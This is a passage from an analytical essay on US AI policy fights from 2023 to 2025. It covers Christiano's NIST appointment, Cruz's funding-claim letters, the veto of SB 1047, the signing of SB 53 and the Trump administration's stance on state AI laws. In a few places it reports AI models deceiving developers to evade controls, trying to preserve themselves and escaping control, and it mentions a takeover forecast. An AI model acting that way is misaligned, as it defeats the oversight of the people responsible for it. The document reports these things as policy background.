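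VentureBeat attributed this to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it did not name. It did not report whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process. VentureBeat published the story before hearing back from Raimondo, Christiano or the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly.

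Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only expert it quoted by name, did not clearly side with the rebels. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required. He also understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, since they were used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He said it would be a shame if the appointment drove out the agency's best people. On X, he added that the government should celebrate a quick hire, since the order's deadlines required one.

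Some fear of this kind is reasonable and does not depend on any theory about effective altruism. NIST needs companies to trust its measurements, and a senior official with strong public views about the results, as Christiano had, might damage that trust. NIST might also have to judge the methods of ARC Evals, which had grown out of his research centre.

Raimondo appointed Christiano in April anyway. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes him as head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models. It bases the choice on his qualifications. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. ChatGPT depended on that method. The department did not mention effective altruism or the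 reported revolt. No resignation over the appointment seems to have become public.

Raimondo appointed four others on the same day. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, joined as senior adviser, responsible for bringing in civil society organisations. He had written a book arguing that big philanthropy often harms democracy, so his appointment counts against the claim that a billionaire's foundation had captured the institute.

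The press used Christiano's origins against him more openly than any official did. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) called him a leader of the movement that Sam Bankman-Fried had popularised, and described his appointment as part of an "infiltration" by "hardcore Effective Altruism ideologues". It also claimed that he saw a "50/50" chance of AI causing the extinction of all humanity, which isn't what he had written. In a post of April 2023 he put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 per cent. He gave a separate figure of 46 per cent for the chance that humanity would have irreversibly spoiled its future by then, which includes outcomes that people would survive. He described both numbers as his own rough guesses.

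### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024, Cruz made the funding claim himself in letters to the Commerce Department and three other agencies. He announced the inquiry in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He wanted to know who had carried out the tasks in Biden's order. He suspected that agencies had borrowed staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government and keep paying them.

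In his letter to Raimondo, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz cited Bordelon's October article for the worry that AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their funders. He called Moskovitz "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement" and, citing the *New York Post*, said Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were directing policy from the inside, which doesn't follow, because Moskovitz ran a company that makes software for managing office work. Cruz also described Christiano as the head of the whole institute, which Kelly ran.

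Cruz had a stronger point about record-keeping. In 2022, Congress's auditors found that the government's personnel office did not know how often agencies used the programme, as Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) noted. Anyone judging a funding claim needs that information, even someone who thinks the claim is false.

Records that came out later show that Matheny, while at the White House, used the same law to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy almost entirely funded. The *Washington Examiner* found that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The *Examiner* acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

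In the same letter to Raimondo, Cruz complained that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had paid for staff at the White House science office, which was pursuing what Cruz considered an alarmist agenda on "algorithmic discrimination". That office had produced the *Blueprint* that Venkatasubramanian helped to write. Nothing suggests that Schmidt paid Venkatasubramanian, who had compared Open Philanthropy's network to Schmidt's. But AI ethicists had used this kind of claim about funding against the safety camp, and now a senator who wanted neither camp's rules was using it too.

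By September, when he wrote to Matheny, Cruz was mainly worried about speech. He argued that the order would let the government decide what Americans could read, and that RAND had earlier helped officials censor social media. He listed RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy, which he wrongly called "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but did not discuss whether AI might kill anyone.

Two months later, Cruz made a different kind of origin claim. In a letter dated 21 November 2024 and posted on the Senate Commerce Committee website, he asked Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that was about to host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. He argued that the Centre was lobbying for a foreign interest and should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. As evidence, he listed the Centre's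 comments to federal agencies, its appearance at a Senate forum, its meetings with policymakers and NIST's citations of its work. According to Reuters, the Centre said it was aware of the request.

In his letter, Cruz complained about Europe. He could easily have brought up the subculture, since the Centre had grown out of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Open Philanthropy had been a major funder, but he mentioned neither. A foreign origin suited his argument about American sovereignty better than a Californian one would have. He quoted Yoshua Bengio on "epidemics of automated fake news" and treated AI safety as a campaign against disinformation, bias and inequality, which were mostly the AI ethicists' subjects.

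Cruz was in the minority when he wrote these letters requesting information. They show that the funding claim had reached official correspondence, but he does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry. The foreign version of the claim was still in use in July 2026, when Rep. Gooden's office (2026) published a request for the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI.

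### From safety to standards

In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish a federal centre to evaluate the reliability and safety of AI systems (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Congress did not pass it, and the institute's future depended on the next administration. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute.

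On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would set voluntary standards with companies, test American and foreign models, and resist what he considered needless foreign regulation of American technology. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

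Lutnick did not blame effective altruists. His point about demonstrable risks resembles the House committee's letter, and his point about censorship resembles Cruz's. Neither point depends on a claim about where the extinction warning came from. The institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept much of its testing, as Britain's institute had done four months earlier.

Concern about Chinese AI gave the government a reason to keep the institute. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) had urged Lutnick to give it a larger role in understanding Chinese AI. Obernolte, one of the members of Congress who had criticised NIST in 2023, later announced a bill to make the renamed centre permanent, MeriTalk reported.

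### Signs of influence on the order, the grant and the appointment

Biden's order repeats neither kind of argument from origins. It doesn't cite Turing, Geoffrey Hinton or the extinction statement. Its definition of a powerful model does include part of the safety camp's concern, the danger that a model could evade human control through deception. The order also moved policy in the direction that advocates wanted, though only as far as reports and tests, but there are other explanations for this. The leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models, and officials were worried about weapons and fraud. Bruce Reed, who oversaw the order as a deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden's concern had grown after he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. RAND has admitted that it influenced the text by supplying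 recommendations to officials who wanted them. There is no sign that the standing of the scientists who signed the open letters decided anything in the order.

Critics' claims about effective altruism had no visible effect on the order either. Bordelon published his first article only 17 days before Biden signed the order.

The RAND grant is the critics' strongest example. They wanted NIST to keep its distance from RAND, and no award to RAND seems to have followed. But in their official letter, the leaders of NIST's oversight committee criticized the field's methods and did not mention effective altruism, so only anonymous sources connect the outcome to the funding claim. The lack of a competition would have been enough to explain the outcome, because an agency short of money has good reason to change course when committee leaders from both parties complain about its procedure.

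The origin claim about Christiano appeared in the press before and after Raimondo made her decision, but it did not stop her from appointing him. The official announcement praised the new staff as "the best in their fields", which is an appeal to authority only in the sense that any employer's praise for new hires is one. The job was to test language models, and Christiano had experience building and testing them.

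## California, 2024 and 2025: the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early 2024, so some states began writing their own. That February, Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the California Senate, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. He wanted California to go further than President Biden's order by requiring large developers to run safety tests and letting the state sue those whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

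The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent that. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, or similarly grave harm from a model acting with little human oversight. The bill also required yearly outside audits and gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers. The state would plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers who couldn't afford their own.

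In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help to write and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that came up with CalCompute. Scott Alexander later gave the supporters' account on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. He writes that a former girlfriend explained AI risk to Senator Wiener, who took it seriously. He also cites a *New York Times* report that the senator got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. Critics who said that the bill came out of the AI safety community were therefore largely right.

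### The attack on the sponsors

When someone posted a list of SB 1047 supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quoted him and noted that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety.

Dean Ball, then an analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wrote the longest version. He later worked on AI policy in Donald Trump's White House. *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* appeared in the online magazine Pirate Wires shortly before the State Assembly voted. Ball asked why Senator Wiener kept defending a bill that so many people in technology opposed, and answered that effective altruists had influenced the senator for years.

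According to Ball, groups like the Center for AI Safety occupy a "parallel universe". He wrote that they have worried about AI for decades and built their thinking on ideas such as an intelligence explosion and an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals. In his account, they win over uninformed people with "quasi-scientific jargon", and a handful of academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, "lend credibility to this rhetoric". The Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and, Ball wrote, had drafted the bill "in all but name". Open Philanthropy had also given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, Senator Wiener's best-known cause.

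The Center did receive the money and help write the bill. But Ball also quotes Nathan Calvin, one of its lawyers, as saying that it set up a lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener, so the senator had apparently sought advice himself. The housing connection is much weaker evidence of influence, because a foundation that funds groups a politician already agrees with on one subject doesn't give him its opinions on another.

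Ball also claimed that almost every relevant party outside effective altruism opposed the bill, without mentioning Economic Security Project Action. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA later supported it too. Ball replied that the actors disliked AI in general and knew little about catastrophic risk. That is a fair reason not to count them as experts, but in giving it he conceded that the bill had support outside the "parallel universe".

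Ball's description of the community would count against the bill only if the bill depended on ideas that nobody outside the community accepted. Most of the critical harms were weapons and cyber-attacks, which Biden's order had also covered. The provisions on shutting models down and on models acting alone were closer to the ideas Ball mocked. But if Hinton and Bengio had examined those ideas and found them sound, people outside the community did accept them. Ball doesn't explain why else scientists of their standing would give their support.

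Ball's point about procedure was better. More than 150 people, including critics of the extinction warning, had spoken at Chuck Schumer's forums, and Ball thought the Senate had become calmer and better informed as a result. He saw no equivalent in Sacramento, which he called an "ideological monoculture". In answer to this kind of complaint, Senator Wiener pointed out that he had published an outline in September 2023 and consulted start-ups, investors and academics for most of a year.

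The most personal charge concerned Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tested AI systems for weaknesses, and Pirate Wires reported that it might sell compliance services if the bill became law. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares, which Alexander values at about $20 million. He told *TechCrunch* that he wanted to send a clear signal, and invited the bill's venture capitalist opponents to do the same. The conflict of interest was a good reason to read the auditing provisions closely, but once he had given up the shares, critics needed to say what was wrong with them.

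Hendrycks made a similar argument about his opponents. According to Goldman, he told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". If so, their opposition was no evidence that the bill was bad. His prediction was easier to test than most claims about motives, because the same people had a milder bill to consider a year later.

### Four professors and a senator reply

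On 7 August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. Their letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They appealed to their own authority as "some of the experts who understand these systems most", and said they were confident that the risks were probable and significant enough to justify safety testing. Lessig's signature strengthened this appeal because the other three had no special knowledge of liability law.

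They also gave arguments that a legislator could check. The bill did not require licences or permission to release a model, and it let companies assess their own risks. Large developers had already promised to take many of the same steps voluntarily. The professors also wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies "should have no issue" with being accountable for them. This argument was weak, because a company can spend a great deal on lawyers and auditors to prevent something that would never have happened.

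The professors predicted that rejecting the bill would look like a worse mistake within a year, when more capable systems arrived. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with a product that July, although no catastrophe had happened.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote to Senator Wiener on the same day as the professors, complaining that his bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks". His reply, Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, objected that "certain opponents" regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about something like the *Terminator* films. Lofgren had not used the word. He wrote that such risks "are not the focus of this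 legislation", and that the bill dealt with new pathogens and attacks on power grids and banks. The authorities he cited included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he did not mention Hinton or Bengio.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI and wrote about AI on LessWrong, said he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. An investigator could check whether Microsoft had approval regardless of Kokotajlo's standing or friendships. CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports his belief that SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly. He also predicted that the bill would not stifle progress, according to The Nation (2024).

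The large companies' positions complicated the claim that the bill served them. Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI joined them in August, arguing that the federal government should handle the matter. Senator Wiener's office (2024) replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* that the company's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". Anthropic suggested amendments, and its chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported the bill because of the "risk to the public".

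### Fei-Fei Li as a rival authority

The bill's opponents also had scientists on their side, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. The most useful to opponents was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whom journalists often call the "godmother of AI". She had led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which Hinton and two students demonstrated the power of deep learning in 2012.

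Li published an op-ed in *Fortune* on 6 August. According to CalChamber, the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, she called the bill "well-meaning" but said it would harm universities and small companies. She argued that developers can't foresee every use of their models, and that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if somebody might switch them off. She also wrote that the bill would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", so she accepted that the danger was real but disputed the remedy. She probably knew more than Hinton did about how students use open models.

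Politicians used Li's name much as advocates had used his. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Alexander notes that she said Li was viewed as "California's top AI academic". Supporters replied that Li had founded a company worth more than a billion dollars with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, which was leading the campaign against the bill. Neither the op-ed nor Pelosi's statement had mentioned this. The complaint has the same form and limits as the one about Hendrycks. Readers deserved to know about the investment, but it couldn't show whether the shutdown rule would hurt open-source developers.

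The trade group NetChoice similarly tried to use research as an authority. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) dismissed the harms the bill addressed as "entirely theoretical" and quoted a new academic study's conclusion that language models posed no existential threat because they couldn't acquire skills independently. The study examined models older than GPT-4. It was also about what models do by themselves, while the passage it was meant to support was about people using them to make weapons.

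### What opponents told officials

Opponents' letters to officials contained none of Ball's accusations. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer sent Senator Wiener a fourteen-page letter about costs, vague definitions, perjury, open source and the constitutional limits on state interference with trade. The firm did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or Hendrycks.

The bill required developers to certify under penalty of perjury how large the risks of an untested technology were. The firm's letter argued persuasively that lawyers would respond by listing every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates useless. But the letter was misleading when it counted three existing models above 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations as evidence that the law would soon apply to start-ups. In the bill, that figure applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model the law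 already covered, while the firm was counting the computing used to train models from scratch.

In her letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the standards the bill relied on did not yet exist. She saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but plenty that AI was already spreading discrimination and misinformation. She also feared that companies would stop releasing open models. Eight months earlier, she had signed the House committee's letter to NIST, which made a similar complaint about immature science. She told Senator Wiener she was confident of his good intentions.

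Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it reached him. In the passages quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they objected to unfinished standards, burdens on open-source developers and harm to the state's economy, but did not attack the sponsors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state.

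Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly. They too left out effective altruism, but their footnotes show that officials were using work by AI ethics scholars as evidence about the technology. They cited Emily Bender's testimony to a House committee as contradicting many of the bill's assumptions. They also cited a paper co-written by Deborah Raji on disagreements over basic definitions in AI safety. In another footnote they claimed that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent abilities and "sparks" of general intelligence. This overstated the analysis, which showed that some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Models may still acquire the abilities gradually.

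Such objections led to changes in the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that Senator Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and the planned new agency, and limited when the attorney general could sue. After Tan and others raised concerns about small developers, he exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model. Wiener could address these complaints by redrafting the bill, but that could not change who its sponsors were.

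### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate by Alexander's count. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Marc Andreessen thanked him on X for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for risky purposes. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He did not mention effective altruism, the sponsors, Hinton, Bengio or Turing.

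Alexander found this reasoning absurd. He doubted that anyone wanted the bill to cover small models, since opponents had demanded the exemption and supporters had gladly agreed to it. But the complaint was more reasonable than he suggested. Sara Hooker, a researcher at Cohere, had argued in July 2024 that the amount of computing used to build a model is a poor guide to its risk, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model built with much less computing than its American rivals used. Still, Newsom didn't propose a stricter bill that would cover small models, so this can hardly have been his main reason for the veto.

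Lobbying is a more obvious explanation for the veto. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, and trade groups wrote to the governor. One of these groups, Chamber of Progress, complained in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* of laws based on "science fiction fantasies". Alexander suspects that donors influenced Newsom, especially the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander's account is partisan and relies on anonymous sources, and he doesn't know what Conway said to Newsom. But Newsom did remind the senators early in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

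Opposition from Pelosi and her House colleagues probably made a veto easier, because Newsom could reject the bill without seeming to side with Republicans or venture capitalists. *Politico* reported a theory that Pelosi wanted to deny Senator Wiener a victory before he could run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi said on KQED that the matter "has nothing to do with elections". Her motive matters little in explaining the veto, since her opposition was useful to Newsom either way.

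The evidence that Newsom's office listened to Lofgren is better. In August she had said she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same words about the federal AI Safety Institute's work, and like her he described the field as "still in its infancy". Both may have taken the phrases from somewhere else, but they also made the same argument. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), a statement from House Science Committee Democrats, she repeated that any framework should rest on "empirical data".

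Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 disagreed about how to measure public opinion. The Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll that described the bill as a threat to small companies before asking people about it, and found more opposition than support. Supporters called the wording biased. The two sides then agreed on a neutral question, and Alexander reports that 62 per cent of Californians supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before the poll, so few would have punished Newsom for a veto, but the result still makes it hard to describe the bill as something only a sect wanted.

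Newsom may not have needed an extraordinary reason to veto SB 1047. He vetoed about one in six of the bills that reached him that year. At a technology conference on 17 September, he had already expressed concern about a chilling effect on open source and said of AI's risks, "I can't solve for everything."

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) named three people to help develop better rules: Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Supporters of SB 1047 saw Li's appointment as a reward for helping to defeat the bill.

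The three led a working group that published a draft report in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. They asked Bengio and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, to review it. They recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders verify some of it, that companies report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They also argued that governments need not see a harm before acting, just as nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode over a city to know that it would do terrible damage. In the final version they added that evidence of risks from weapons and from losing control of AI systems had grown since March.

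Senator Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first contained little more than CalCompute and whistleblower protections. In July he added transparency rules based on the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those whose models used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
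| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new model |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
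| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat violations | Up to $1 million for each violation |
| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The law Newsom signed is much weaker than SB 1047, but it includes the ideas that Ball had mocked. It counts a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In a background paper for a hearing on AI, California State Assembly committee staff called the risks from frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but noted that researchers had found models behaving deceptively and trying to preserve themselves.

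Encode and a group related to Economic Security Project Action sponsored SB 53 too. The Secure AI Project, a newer organisation from the AI safety community, joined them, but the Center for AI Safety did not. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they had already accepted federal or European rules. Trade groups opposed the bill, mostly because they feared conflicting state laws. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, that June.

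Critics said much less about effective altruism in the debate over SB 53. Ball wrote that the bill's drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint, so his objections to SB 1047 had not been only about its sponsors. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. That objection gives some support to Hendrycks's charge that the firm would oppose almost any such bill, although a firm can consistently hold that only Congress should make these rules.

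In August 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit by Musk, subpoenaed Encode to find out whether he was funding the group. Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said that Musk was not and that OpenAI had also demanded Encode's private messages about SB 53. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the lawsuit, so OpenAI had reason to ask about a connection, but the brief hardly explains why it wanted Encode's correspondence with legislators. Calvin made the demand public only after Newsom had signed the bill, and louder accusations from Washington that autumn also came too late to affect it.

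### Comparing the two decisions

SB 1047 and SB 53 came from the same senator, covered the same subject, and had two of the same sponsors or their sister groups. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because of where it came from, he should have been reluctant to sign SB 53, because the AI safety community was still promoting it and Anthropic, which critics often tied to effective altruism, was its most prominent corporate supporter.

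This is fairly good evidence against the simplest account of the critics' success, that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because a fringe had written it. It doesn't rule out that the source of the warning influenced him. In 2024 the warning came with the Center for AI Safety's name on it, and in 2025 it came partly from a Stanford professor, a former judge and a dean, all of whom Newsom had chosen himself. Perhaps he would have rejected the same text if it had come from those who gave the warning in 2024.

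Comparing the two bills can't isolate the effect of the messengers, because the text and the circumstances changed as well. Under SB 53, companies faced lower costs and smaller penalties, and they had less reason to lobby. Researchers also had more evidence about dangerous AI abilities by then, and the US Senate had voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Newsom never had to decide on SB 1047's text with Li's endorsement, or on SB 53's text without the report, so there is no decision that would show the messengers' effect separately.

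### Signs of influence on the two bills

Newsom did not repeat the claim that SB 1047 came from a cult or from effective altruists, and neither did Lofgren in her letters. The veto moved policy in the direction Ball and Andreessen wanted, but lobbying, the House Democrats' objections, the risk to California's companies and doubts about the science are enough to explain it, and Newsom's message reflects several of them. The complaint about thin evidence is the only argument from the bill's opponents that shows any sign of having influenced his reasoning, and Lofgren made it without any claim about the sponsors.

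The appeal to the authority of Hinton and Bengio did not prevent the veto of SB 1047, partly because Li, Ng and LeCun disagreed with them about the bill. A politician could therefore find an eminent scientist to support either position.

The working group is a stronger case. The legislature credited it in SB 53's opening findings with recommending sound principles, and several of the law's main provisions follow the group's recommendations. Newsom had appointed its leaders after rejecting a stricter bill, so he may have wanted respectable support for a law he was already willing to sign. But Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 after the group's report appeared, and he would probably have written different rules without it.

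## The Trump White House in 2025: David Sacks and the fight over state AI laws

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 with the venture capitalist David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. While in office, both men said on X that effective altruists had too much influence over AI policy.

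### Revoking Biden's order

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's actions. The AI order appears in the list between one on COVID vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening passage, Trump blamed diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" for the country's troubles, and gave no reason that concerned AI.

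Trump gave his reasons three days later in a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), his staff complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control" and of burdens on private companies. They also credited the second order with revoking Biden's, but Trump's notice to Congress that March, *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025), correctly credits the first.

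The revocation kept a campaign promise. At a rally in late 2023, Trump promised to repeal Biden's order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Defense One (2024) reported that the Republican platform of July 2024 said the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

The platform's phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" is loosely an origin claim, since it is used to condemn ideas for the political side they belong to. But it refers to the left, so it doesn't fit as an attack on effective altruism. Biden's order had dealt with both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and Republicans more often called the concern with discrimination left-wing. In January Trump's staff kept the platform's language about free speech and "human flourishing" but left out the phrase about left-wing ideas.

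None of these documents mentions effective altruism, though some of Trump's supporters made the connection. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who wrote on X that "AI doomers & decels" had worked hard to put the order in place. In the same article, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, called the order "government overreach", which is much closer to what the White House said.

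The administration also kept some of the safety camp's programme. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for testing frontier models for national security risks. But it also suggested that states with burdensome AI rules should lose federal money.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance made the administration's fullest public case against safety rules at the Paris summit on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and called for power stations and chip factories.

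Vance made a profit claim but did not mention effective altruism. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

Vance made Marc Andreessen's argument about bootleggers but left out the Baptists. He put it as a question, which is more defensible than Andreessen's version because an official can investigate each rule and might find that it does benefit the public. He also said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window".

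In a separate complaint about ideology, he said that governments, businesses and nonprofits had pushed "ahistorical social agendas" through AI. His examples were image generators that drew George Washington as black and First World War soldiers as women.

Vance was also willing to read people Sacks distrusted. In May he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027", a forecast of a possible AI takeover by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Asked whether the United States might pause development if the danger became clear, Vance said he didn't know and wondered whether China would pause too, and he did not bring up Kokotajlo's friends or funders.

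### A ten-year moratorium

That spring House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal measure overrides or blocks state laws, and it would have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws as well as new ones. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta that Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supported.

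Senate rules allow a bill of this kind to pass with a simple majority only if its provisions concern the budget. To meet this requirement, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Cruz's side meant the condition to apply to about $500 million of new money, but advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI might lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. This gave senators from rural states a reason to oppose the moratorium even if they had no opinion about AI.

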